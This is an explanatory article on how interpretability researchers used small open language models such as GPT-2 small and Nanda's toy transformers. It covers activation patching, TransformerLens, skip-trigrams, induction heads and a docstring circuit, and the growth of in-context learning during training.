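# Small open language models in interpretability research: GPT-2, Pythia, TinyStories and toy transformers

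## Why the study of model internals needed small open models

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning that examines the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it computes its outputs. Much of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict how a text continues. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in such a network to improve its predictions, but it doesn't produce a description of the procedure the network follows. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering that procedure to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

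From about 2021, much of this research used a few small models that anyone could download. The best known is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Others are the Pythia suite from the non-profit EleutherAI, the TinyStories models, which were trained on simple children's stories, and "toy" language models, which are transformers with one to four layers trained on ordinary text. All of them were far weaker than the commercial models of the time. Researchers used them because they could inspect their internals, run them cheaply and, in the smallest cases, follow the computation by hand.

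### What a transformer does with a sentence

GPT-2, GPT-3 and most later language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model takes text split into tokens (common words and fragments of rarer ones) and predicts the next token at every position. Information can pass only from earlier positions to later ones.

The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and each embedding in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. The model adds a token's embedding to a second list that encodes the token's position, and the result is the first value of the residual stream at that position. Every later part of the model reads from the residual stream and adds an output to it. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel because it is only a running sum of these outputs and does no processing itself.

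Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns weights, which add up to one, to the current position and every earlier one. It then adds a weighted average of what it reads from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP then processes each position separately, through a row of units called neurons. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and an MLP of 3,072 neurons. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

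A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it learns during training, and they stay the same whatever text it later processes. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text, such as the contents of the residual stream or the output of a neuron.

### Intervening on a running model

Looking at activations shows what a model computes but not which parts of the computation matter for a given answer. To find out, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the widely used TransformerLens library, gives an example with GPT-2 small. The prompt begins with "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the sensible next word is "John". GPT-2 small gives "John" a logit 4.276 higher than "Mary", which makes "John" about 72 times as probable.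 This gap, called the logit difference, measures how well the model performs the task. Changing the second "Mary" to "John" makes "Mary" the right answer, and the logit difference, still calculated as "John" minus "Mary", drops to −2.738.

The tutorial then applies activation patching. The researcher runs the original ("clean") prompt and saves its activations, then runs the altered ("corrupted") prompt and, at one chosen place, overwrites the activation with the saved one. The rest of the model computes as usual from there. The result goes on a scale:

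(patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. A patch that raised the logit difference from −2.738 to 0.769 would score 0.5. Repeating this for the residual stream at every layer and position takes about 200 runs and shows where the information that determines the answer is located. In this case, the information stays at the position of the second "Mary", the only word that differs between the two prompts, until layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), where attention heads move it to the final position.

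*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes patching in the other direction, where the researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and measures the damage. This tests whether the model was relying on the activation that was replaced, whereas restoring a clean activation tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back. The two tests can disagree when several components do the same job.

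Ablation is a blunter intervention that removes a component's output. When the tutorial sets one first-layer head's output to zero on an ordinary sentence, the model's average prediction error (its loss) rises from 3.999 to 5.453. The typical probability that the model gives the correct next token falls from about 1 in 55 to 1 in 233. But zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the head's usual output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced each output with its average over similar sentences. This removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps what is constant.

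Researchers run many such experiments to find a circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. To test a proposed circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it and checked how much of the logit difference remained. Their circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary contained 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

### Access to weights and activations

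This work requires access to the model's parameters and activations, and the ability to overwrite an activation in the middle of a run. A company that sells access to a model through an application programming interface (API) typically accepts text and returns text. Even if the API also returned the probability of each token, an outsider could only measure the logit difference and couldn't find out which heads produced it.

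In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask what access to a language model researchers need to draw different kinds of conclusion. They conclude that closed models do not allow mechanistic interpretability, and that models with downloadable weights "sometimes" do, because some questions also require the training data or the training code. They also point out that commercial models change without notice and then disappear, which is a problem for any science that builds on earlier results. Two versions of GPT-3.5 that other researchers compared in 2023 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that work. A downloaded copy of GPT-2 small stays fixed, so an attention head that one group describes is the same in everyone else's copy.

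Between 2020 and 2022, the people with full access to large models were mostly employees of the companies that trained them. OpenAI offered GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, through a paid API, and AI21 Labs and Cohere sold their models the same way. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes that external researchers had no access to the raw models behind these services. By contrast, *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal tool that let Anthropic's researchers read or overwrite activations in any model the company trained, including models too large for a single machine.

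Meta tried to narrow the gap in May 2022. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained that the commercial models were "difficult to study" without access to their weights, and presented a series of open models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest was of little use to most academics, because its weights alone take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### The cost in memory and computation

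GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, a total that can be calculated from its dimensions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of parameters in a standard transformer's layers as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. For GPT-2 small, with twelve layers and a width of 768, that comes to 85 million. The token embeddings (50,257 × 768) and position embeddings (1,024 × 768) add the other 39 million. Published figures vary, and the TransformerLens tutorial's "80M" is close to the count without embeddings.

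Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The compute needed to run GPT-2 small and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, can therefore be compared using their parameter counts. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, who had access to Chinchilla as employees, report in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) that it has 80 layers of 64 heads.

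| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 70 billion |
| Memory for the parameters | 0.5 GB (4 bytes each) | 140 GB (2 bytes each) |
| Attention heads | 144 | 5,120 |
| Operations per token in one run | 0.25 billion | 140 billion |
| Operations to patch every head once, 20-token prompt | 0.7 trillion | 14,000 trillion |

Each run takes about 560 times more computation per token in Chinchilla than in GPT-2, and patching every head once takes about 36 times as many runs, so the whole experiment takes about 20,000 times more. A processor that sustained a trillion operations a second would finish the GPT-2 experiment in under a second and the Chinchilla experiment in about four hours. Chinchilla's parameters would also take up 140 gigabytes of memory, while the data-centre graphics cards of the period held at most 80. The times above are for a single pair of prompts.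 Researchers average over many pairs to avoid mistaking a quirk of one sentence for a mechanism, and the computation grows in proportion.

Researchers might also want to patch units smaller than heads, such as individual neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, and patching each one would need its own run. GPT-2 small has about 38 million on a prompt of the same length, so patching every one is unattractive even in a small model.

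Attribution patching needs less compute. It estimates each patch's effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure responds to a very small change in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once. Because the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components, the gap between the two models shrinks from 20,000-fold to roughly the 560-fold difference per token.

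Attribution patching is less accurate than exact patching because a gradient describes small changes, and a patch can be a large one. Kramár and colleagues found that the method misses important components when a head's attention is already close to all-or-nothing, because the gradient there is almost zero, and when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. They therefore use the estimates as a filter and patch the leading candidates exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2. In a small model, a researcher studying heads can skip the approximation and patch every head exactly.

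### TransformerLens

Even with the weights on disk, experiments were inconvenient because the standard software for running language models hides intermediate values, and each family of models arranges and names its parts differently. Neel Nanda left Anthropic, where he had worked on interpretability, to do independent research and found almost no public tools for such experiments. In 2022 he wrote a library, first called EasyTransformer and later TransformerLens, inspired mainly by Anthropic's Garcon.

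The library loads a model and places a "hook point" at every activation. A researcher can save all activations from a run with one command, or attach a short function to any hook point to replace the value there while the model runs. The John and Mary experiment takes a few dozen lines of code. The library supported more than 40 models at the time of the tutorial and used the same names for their parts, so code written for GPT-2 small ran on the others with little change. Nanda wrote in the notebook that he aimed to keep the gap between an idea and its result as short as possible. That gap depends on the size of the model as much as on the software.

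Small models could be studied on free hardware. Google's Colab service runs code notebooks on remote machines from a web browser, and a tutorial by StefanHex, from a training programme in the winter of 2022, shows newcomers how to patch GPT-2 small and a two-layer model on a free account. The free account was barely sufficient, and a reader later posted a revised notebook to stop it running out of graphics memory.

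TransformerLens now covers far more than small models. Its original design required the developers to rewrite each new architecture inside the library, and support fell behind. In April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a redesign that keeps each model's original code and wraps hook points around it. The library now lists more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families. Code written for earlier versions still runs, but the original loading method will be removed in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. Very large models remain awkward to run because version 3.0 dropped the old setting for spreading a model across several graphics cards, and the replacement is still being worked out, according to the TransformerLens migration guide.

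### Running, training and analysing a model

Small models lowered three barriers by very different amounts. The cost of running a model almost vanished, as the arithmetic above shows. Researchers also have more alternatives to small models for getting around this barrier than for the other two. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, built a shared service that runs researchers' experiment code on a large open model already loaded on remote machines.

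The computation needed for training is harder to reduce. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, over billions of tokens. A model with GPT-2 small's dimensions needs about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations on the default schedule of Kaplan and colleagues, which uses 131 billion tokens. A graphics card sustaining 50 trillion operations a second would take about 15 days. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, would take the same card about 200 years, by the method of calculation in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Anyone who wants to alter a model's architecture, or to watch a mechanism form during training, must train a model or find one whose makers published its intermediate states. For a small group, 15 days per attempt is still a serious constraint, and one reason to work with models of only one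 or two layers.

Using a small model reduces the work of analysis by hand less than it reduces the other barriers. An attention head can read what any head in an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, so the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of heads. A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has 144 possible connections, GPT-2 small has 9,504, and Chinchilla has nearly 13 million. Cheaper computing does not shorten the time a person needs to work out what each connection does.

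This may help explain a pattern that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found in a survey of 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, although much better open models were available. They suspect engineering obstacles, but the labour of analysis would produce the same pattern, and the survey data are not enough to tell which is responsible.

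GPT-2 small takes more work to analyse than the two-layer model, even though both fit on a free account. StefanHex patched GPT-2 small on a sentence that introduces Alex Hart and then repeats "Alex", to see how the model arrives at "Hart". The relevant information moved between positions gradually, over several layers, whereas in the two-layer model each step happened in a single layer and a handful of heads accounted for most of it. That analysis followed only the heads. GPT-2 small also has 36,864 neurons in its MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues had made so little progress with MLPs that for most of their 2021 work they studied transformers without any.

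## Attention-only transformers with one to four layers

The transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in 2021 have at most two layers, and each layer contains only attention heads. The group left out MLPs partly because they wanted to study attention heads on their own. An earlier project, the Distill Circuits thread, had reverse-engineered parts of an image-recognition network, but that kind of network has no attention heads. The group's progress with MLPs had also been slow. MLP neurons should in principle be easy to interpret, because the network applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which should encourage each neuron to take on its own meaning. But the group struggled to form hypotheses about what neurons respond to, except for those about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The group calls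 the omission of MLPs "a major weakness of our work".

There is also a mathematical reason why attention is easier. An MLP's activation function, usually one called GELU, roughly passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, so nobody can simplify an MLP by multiplying its matrices together. A head's attention weights depend on the text in a nonlinear way too. But once those weights are known, everything else the head does is multiplication by fixed matrices. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. The first run records every attention weight, and the second forces the heads to use the recorded weights. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, so they split into a sum of separate terms that a researcher can study one at a time. (This ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer. All of it except one varying scale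 factor folds into the neighbouring matrices.)

Most of the models had twelve heads per layer, each with dimension 64, giving a width of 768, the same as GPT-2 small.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head has four parameter matrices, Q, K, V and O. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies xᵢ by Q to get a "query", and multiplies the stream at each position j, up to and including i, by K to get a "key". The dot product of the query and the key is the attention score:

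score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

The softmax function turns the scores for position i into the attention weights Aᵢⱼ. The head then multiplies each xⱼ by V to get a "value", averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the result by O to bring it back to the full width of the stream:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ

Q and K matter only through the product QᵀK, which determines where the head attends, and V and O matter only through OV, which determines what the head copies from there. The current token therefore affects how much attention each earlier token gets, but not what the head copies from that token.

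Both products act on lists of 768 numbers, which are hard to interpret directly. The embedding matrix E and the unembedding matrix U relate them to tokens. Ignoring position, the residual stream before the first layer is the token's embedding, so the table EᵀQᵀKE contains an attention score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The table U(OV)E gives, for every pair, how much attending to one token raises the logit of the other. Elhage and colleagues call these two tables the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses those names for the smaller matrices QᵀK and OV, and calls the vocabulary-sized tables the "full" circuits. In both usages, "circuit" means a path through a single head, which is narrower than the word's other meaning, the set of components behind a whole behaviour.

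With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Working with them still takes little computation because everything passes through the head's 64 numbers. For example, the full table's eigenvalues can be computed from a 64 × 64 matrix. Elhage and colleagues note that the right algorithm makes such operations instantaneous on an ordinary processor.

### Word pairs and skip-trigrams

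A transformer with no attention layers embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. Its logits are UE times the token, where E is the embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. Earlier tokens can't affect these logits, so the model can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows another. The UE term also appears in every deeper transformer as the "direct path" from the embedding to the unembedding, where it tends to cover pairs that more general rules miss, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

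One attention layer adds a term for each head. With tⱼ standing for the token at position j, the logits at position i are:

logitsᵢ = UE tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (U OʰVʰ E) tⱼ

Each head's term links an earlier token, the current token and a predicted token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can separate the first token from the other two. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the logit of "mind". They found these patterns by looking for the largest entries in the tables. Some made sense only with outside knowledge. One head linked "Israel" and "K" to "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

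Most of the behaviour found in the attention heads was copying. A head raised the probability that the token it attended to would appear next, and it attended mainly from places where that token could plausibly follow. Some heads copied a word even when the tokeniser had split it. For example, "Ralph" is usually one token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" without one. After an "R", these heads attended back to the whole name and predicted "alph".

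The group counted the copying heads by looking at the eigenvalues of each OV table, which avoided reading billions of entries. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of those same tokens. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were strongly positive. The measure is imperfect because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of particular tokens, but it agreed with the researchers' inspection of the tables by eye.

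One-layer models also make a characteristic kind of mistake. The attention weight depends on the earlier token and the current one, while the boost depends on the earlier token and the predicted one. The head has no way to treat the three together. Suppose it has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at", and full attention to "keep" would raise "mind" by 4 and "bay" by 3. Multiplying the two gives these changes in the logits:

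| | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| keep … at | +1.6 | +1.2 |

With these invented numbers, the head promotes "keep at mind" more strongly than "keep at bay". Elhage and colleagues frequently found real cases of such unwanted combinations. Nanda points out that a model can avoid them by using different heads for the two phrases. But the number of heads is limited, and covering more phrases may be worth a few silly predictions. The paper did not measure how much these errors hurt performance. The mistakes are still useful evidence for the method, because someone who saw only the model's text would have little chance of guessing why "keep at mind" had become more likely.

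Whether this counts as fully understanding a one-layer model depends on the standard for understanding. Elhage and colleagues compare it to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where each entry has a clear meaning and no algorithm is hidden, but there is too much for anyone to hold in their head.

### Two layers and the induction head

Heads in a second layer read a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. An earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition chains two movements of information, so the pair of heads acts like one extra "virtual" head.

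Most heads in the two-layer model they analysed did not compose with other heads and simply supplied more skip-trigrams. To check that they could ignore the virtual heads, the researchers ran the model several times with its attention weights frozen, removing paths that passed through two heads, and found only a small effect on its predictions. The important exception was a group of second-layer heads, called induction heads, that used K-composition with one first-layer head that attended mostly to the previous token.

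An induction head continues repeated sequences. Given the text "James Bond sat down. James", it predicts "Bond" as the next token.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with a query for "James" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | James | start marker | no |
| 2 | Bond | James | yes |
| 3 | sat | Bond | no |
| 4 | down | sat | no |
| 5 | . | down | no |
| 6 | James | . | no |

In the first layer, the previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1 and copies information about "James" into the residual stream of "Bond". It does the same at every position, so each token's stream now contains a record of the token before it. This record occupies different directions in the stream from the token's own embedding, so a later head can read either one separately. If O₁ and V₁ belong to the previous-token head, the stream at position 2 is now:

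x₂ = E(Bond) + O₁V₁ E(James) + outputs of other heads

In the second layer, the induction head at position 6 computes its query from the current token, "James". It computes its keys from the records that the first layer added. The key at "Bond" therefore contains "James", and so the query and key match. In symbols, where Q₂ and K₂ belong to the induction head, the important part of the score is:

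score(6, 2) ≈ E(James)ᵀ (Q₂ᵀK₂)(O₁V₁) E(James)

This number is large because the matrices in the middle have learned to give high scores when the tokens on both sides match. The first "James", at position 1, gets little attention because its record contains only the start marker.

The induction head now attends from position 6 to position 2. Its value comes from the embedding of "Bond", not from the record of "James", and its OV circuit copies that token by raising the logit of "Bond". The keys are shifted by one token but the values aren't, so the head attends to the token after the match. When the current token has not appeared before, no key matches, and the head attends to the start marker and adds almost nothing.

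A single layer cannot form an induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that "Bond" and the second "James" initially have no information in common. A head that compares raw tokens could find the first "James", but it could not identify the next position as the useful one. A one-layer model could learn "Bond … James → Bond" as a skip-trigram, but only for names that were common in training, whereas an induction head works for any pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, unlike any ordinary text, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

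The researchers also checked the explanation against the weights. If it is correct, an induction head's OV circuit should copy, and the combined matrix in the score above should match tokens with themselves, so both should have mainly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. The test was not circular, even though the researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, because strong composition does not make the eigenvalues positive.

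The two-head account is a simplification even for this model. After publication, the group found a bug in the code that produced its diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram showed the same role for the previous-token head but more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attended to the last several tokens, which presumably lets them match on more than one word.

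Other groups have since found the same arrangement in models they trained themselves. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies an attention-only model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. The model has two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) reports the same two steps, copying and then matching, in a small two-layer transformer with an MLP and layer normalisation. So the mechanism doesn't seem to result from leaving out the MLPs.

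### What the simplification leaves out

MLPs hold two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer layer, and many attention heads exchange information with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected their approach to explain less than a third of a standard model.

Their models also handled position unusually. GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream, but these models added position information only when computing queries and keys, so heads could not copy it from place to place. The paper notes that position information in the stream makes a second induction algorithm possible, in which heads pass along a token's location instead of its identity. An induction head in GPT-2 may therefore work differently from the one in the example above, even if it makes the same predictions.

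The paper was nevertheless fairly optimistic about larger models. It reported that Anthropic's large models form many induction heads, also built by K-composition with a previous-token head, and that these appeared to be a central driver of in-context learning. It promised the evidence in a second paper. It also speculated that virtual heads, unimportant in its two-layer model, would matter more in deeper ones, because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. Some heads in slightly larger models copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and verb forms. The paper's eigenvalue test was not designed for this looser kind of copying.

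Reading computations directly from weights has remained difficult. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire (2026) wrote that researchers had learned much about the representations inside networks but had made "little progress" on how parameters and nonlinearities compute with them. Goodfire wrote this when introducing a method that splits a language model's parameters into small parts, each responsible for a little of what the model learned.

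### Nanda's twelve toy models

Nanda, one of the core researchers on the 2021 paper, later trained a set of similar models and released them through TransformerLens. According to Nanda's glossary, there are twelve, all 512 wide, in three versions at each depth from one layer to four:

| Version | What each layer contains |
|---|---|
| Attention-only | Attention heads |
| GELU | Attention heads and an MLP with the standard activation function |
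| SoLU | Attention heads and an MLP with a function that Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret |

Each model was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% of them web text and 20% Python code. Code is useful for this research because its strict rules often make it clear which token should come next and what information a model needs to predict it.

The models are tiny. The weights file in Nanda's *Attn_Only_4L512W_C4_Code*, the repository for the four-layer attention-only model, is 221 megabytes, enough for about 55 million numbers at four bytes each. Only 4.2 million of these are in the attention heads, and nearly all the rest are in the tables that convert tokens to and from the residual stream. Training such a model takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, not counting the embedding table, which needs almost no arithmetic. A graphics card that would take 15 days to train a model of GPT-2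 small's dimensions could do this in less than a day.

Outsiders could use these models without spending a day training their own. The set also allowed comparisons that would have been hard to make with models from different sources, because models of the same depth began from the same initial weights and saw the same data in the same order. If the GELU model could do something that the attention-only model of the same depth could not, the MLPs were the likely reason. A researcher could, for instance, check whether adding an MLP removes mistakes like "keep at mind". Comparing models of different depths could show what an extra layer makes possible.

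The one-layer models with MLPs let outside researchers work on interpreting MLP neurons, a problem the 2021 paper had left unsolved. No later layer processes a neuron's output in a one-layer model, so multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives its effect on every token's logit, up to the scaling from layer normalisation. The neuron's inputs are also simple, because they come only from the current token and whatever the attention heads have copied. Researchers later used one-layer models to test sparse autoencoders, which are used to find interpretable features in activations.

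Nanda also saved about 200 checkpoints of each model so that people could look for the moment when a mechanism such as an induction head appears. The repository *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code*, which Nanda created in October 2022, also includes the initial weights and the optimiser's state, which are useful for rerunning or continuing the training. The models remain in use. In August 2026, the download page for the one-layer SoLU model, *SoLU 1L512W C4 Code*, showed about 23,000 downloads in the previous month, although automated scripts may account for many of them.

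Nanda hoped that circuits in these models would turn up again in far larger ones. The models were all trained with a special token at the start of every text, and Nanda warns that they will probably break without it. Heads attend to that token when they have nothing to copy, as the induction head does when it finds no match.

### A circuit for Python docstrings

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) is the most detailed early study of one of these models. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak did the work under Nanda's supervision in a training programme in the winter of 2022. They wanted to find a behaviour that needed more than the two steps of an induction head, so they ran the three-layer and four-layer attention-only models on code and looked for places where the four-layer model did much better.

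The clearest case involved docstrings, the notes that programmers write inside a function to explain it. One common style lists the function's arguments in order:

```
def example(self, load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: first description
    :param size: second description
    :param
```

The next word should be "files". The four-layer model got this right in about 75% of cases, with randomly chosen argument names that it could not have memorised.

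A model could reach the answer in several ways. It could find "size" in the definition and take the argument after it, which is a kind of induction. It could count lines and take the third argument, or rule out the names it has already used and favor the earliest one left. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model did at least the first two, to some degree. To isolate the first, they added extra arguments to the definition so that counting and elimination would give wrong answers. On these harder prompts the model chose the right name 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The average logit difference between the right name and the best wrong one was only 0.5.

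They then patched corrupted activations into clean runs, using three kinds of corrupted prompt, each removing one piece of information. The first replaced the answer "files" in the definition, the second replaced the definition's other arguments, and the third replaced the argument names in the docstring. For each corruption, they patched the residual stream at every layer and position to see where the missing information mattered, then patched each head's output to find which heads had moved it. They averaged the results over 50 prompts.

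The results fit together as follows. Head 1.4 means head 4 of layer 1, with both counts starting from zero.

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "files". The position of "files" now contains a record that "size" came before it.
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 also copies "size" from the second line to the final "param". Here it acts as an induction head. The current token is "param", the previous "param" was followed by "size", and so the head attends to "size". It probably relies on head 0.2 as its previous-token head.
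3. At the final "param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the copied "size" as their query. It matches the record at "files", so they attend there and copy "files" to the output.

The last step closely resembles the James Bond example, except that an earlier head has to fetch "size" first. An ordinary induction head gets its query from the current token, but here that token is "param", which doesn't indicate which argument comes next. This circuit therefore uses Q-composition as well as K-composition, and has an induction step nested inside a larger one.

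In step 2, two earlier lines begin with "param", so a plain induction head should attend equally to "load" and "size". Head 1.4 instead attends much more to "size", the more recent word. It identifies the later line using the output of head 0.4, which spreads its attention almost evenly over all the text so far. Each earlier token gets about a tenth of head 0.4's attention at the tenth token and about a fortieth at the fortieth, so the head's output changes steadily with distance from the start. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two words, head 1.4's attention to them changed accordingly. Swapping the words' position embeddings made little difference.

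Two more heads help, bringing the total to eight of the model's 32. Head 0.5 mostly re-encodes the current token in a form that later heads use, and head 1.2 slightly reduces the chance that the final heads copy a name from the docstring instead of the definition. To test whether these eight heads were enough, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the outputs of the other 24 with outputs from corrupted prompts.

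| Heads left intact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The eight circuit heads | 42% |
| The eight and head 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight and heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All 32 heads | 56% |
| All except heads 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads preserve nearly two-thirds of the full model's advantage over guessing (25 of 39 percentage points). Heimersheim and Janiak wrote, more cautiously, that the circuit recovers up to half of the model's performance. The 58% for eleven heads may not mean a complete recovery, because some heads in the full model make its answers worse, as the last row of the table shows. A partial circuit can therefore reach the full model's score by leaving out harmful heads, even if it also misses helpful ones.

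The test also covered only the list of heads, not the connections between them, so it could have given the same result if two of the heads interacted differently from the description. *Docstring official*, the documentation for a later software library that includes this circuit as a reference case, makes the same point. It adds that the original post left some token positions unspecified, so the library has to include every position in the relevant stretch of text.

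Heimersheim and Janiak's largest unsolved puzzle was how head 1.4 switches between behaviours. It acts as an induction head at "param" and as a previous-token head at a comma. At unrelated words such as "lemon", it attends to the start token and does nothing. The current token doesn't fully determine its behaviour. For example, the head can perform induction at a comma after an equals sign, as in an argument with a default value. This is a problem for the whole approach, because a label such as "induction head" may describe what a head does on one set of prompts and be wrong on others.

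They also couldn't say why the model uses several methods for a task that one would solve. Training on ordinary text may be part of the reason, since the same heads have to serve many purposes. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), a one-layer model with two heads, trained only on a symbolic version of the John and Mary task, solved it perfectly. GPT-2 small's circuit has 26 heads.

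The circuit did not explain the difference between models that had led Heimersheim and Janiak to it. The three-layer attention-only model couldn't do the task, even though the circuit seems to need only three levels of composition, which a three-layer model has room for. They later found that the three-layer GELU model could do it. In the discussion below their post, Nanda suggested that the attention-only model may have lacked training data or capacity, since only about 4 billion of its 22 billion training tokens were Python and its residual stream was only 512 wide.

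## Induction heads in larger models

The induction head, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text, was the clearest mechanism found in the toy models. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the promised second paper, which covered larger models. They proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

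In-context learning means using what appears earlier in a prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a capable model answers "Lima". A head that only copies can't produce this answer, because "Lima" isn't in the prompt. Researchers therefore hypothesized that induction heads in large models also match items more loosely, by similarity of meaning, and complete the pattern by analogy. If so, a mechanism that could be read from the weights of a two-layer model would explain much of what made GPT-3 useful.

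### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Some were toy models with one to six layers, with or without MLPs. Others were Anthropic's full-scale models, which ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. A few had an altered attention mechanism that makes induction easier. The researchers saved 200 checkpoints of each toy model and about 15 of each full-scale model.

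Identifying induction heads from the weights was impractical in large models with MLPs, so the group defined them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of that attended token (copying).

To measure in-context learning, they compared a model's prediction error at two places in a text and averaged over many texts:

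in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

(The paper subtracts in the opposite order, so its scores are negative.) A higher score means the model gains more from the additional text. Scores are in nats, and a loss 0.4 nats lower means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability.

In models with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and somewhat earlier in the toy models. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in its curve. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

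The predictions that changed were those an induction head would affect. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Two changes can coincide because they share a cause, so the group also altered the architecture. The altered models needed no previous-token head, because they mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it:

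new keyⱼ = a · keyⱼ + (1 − a) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learned its own value of a, between 0 and 1. With this change, one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than they did without the change.

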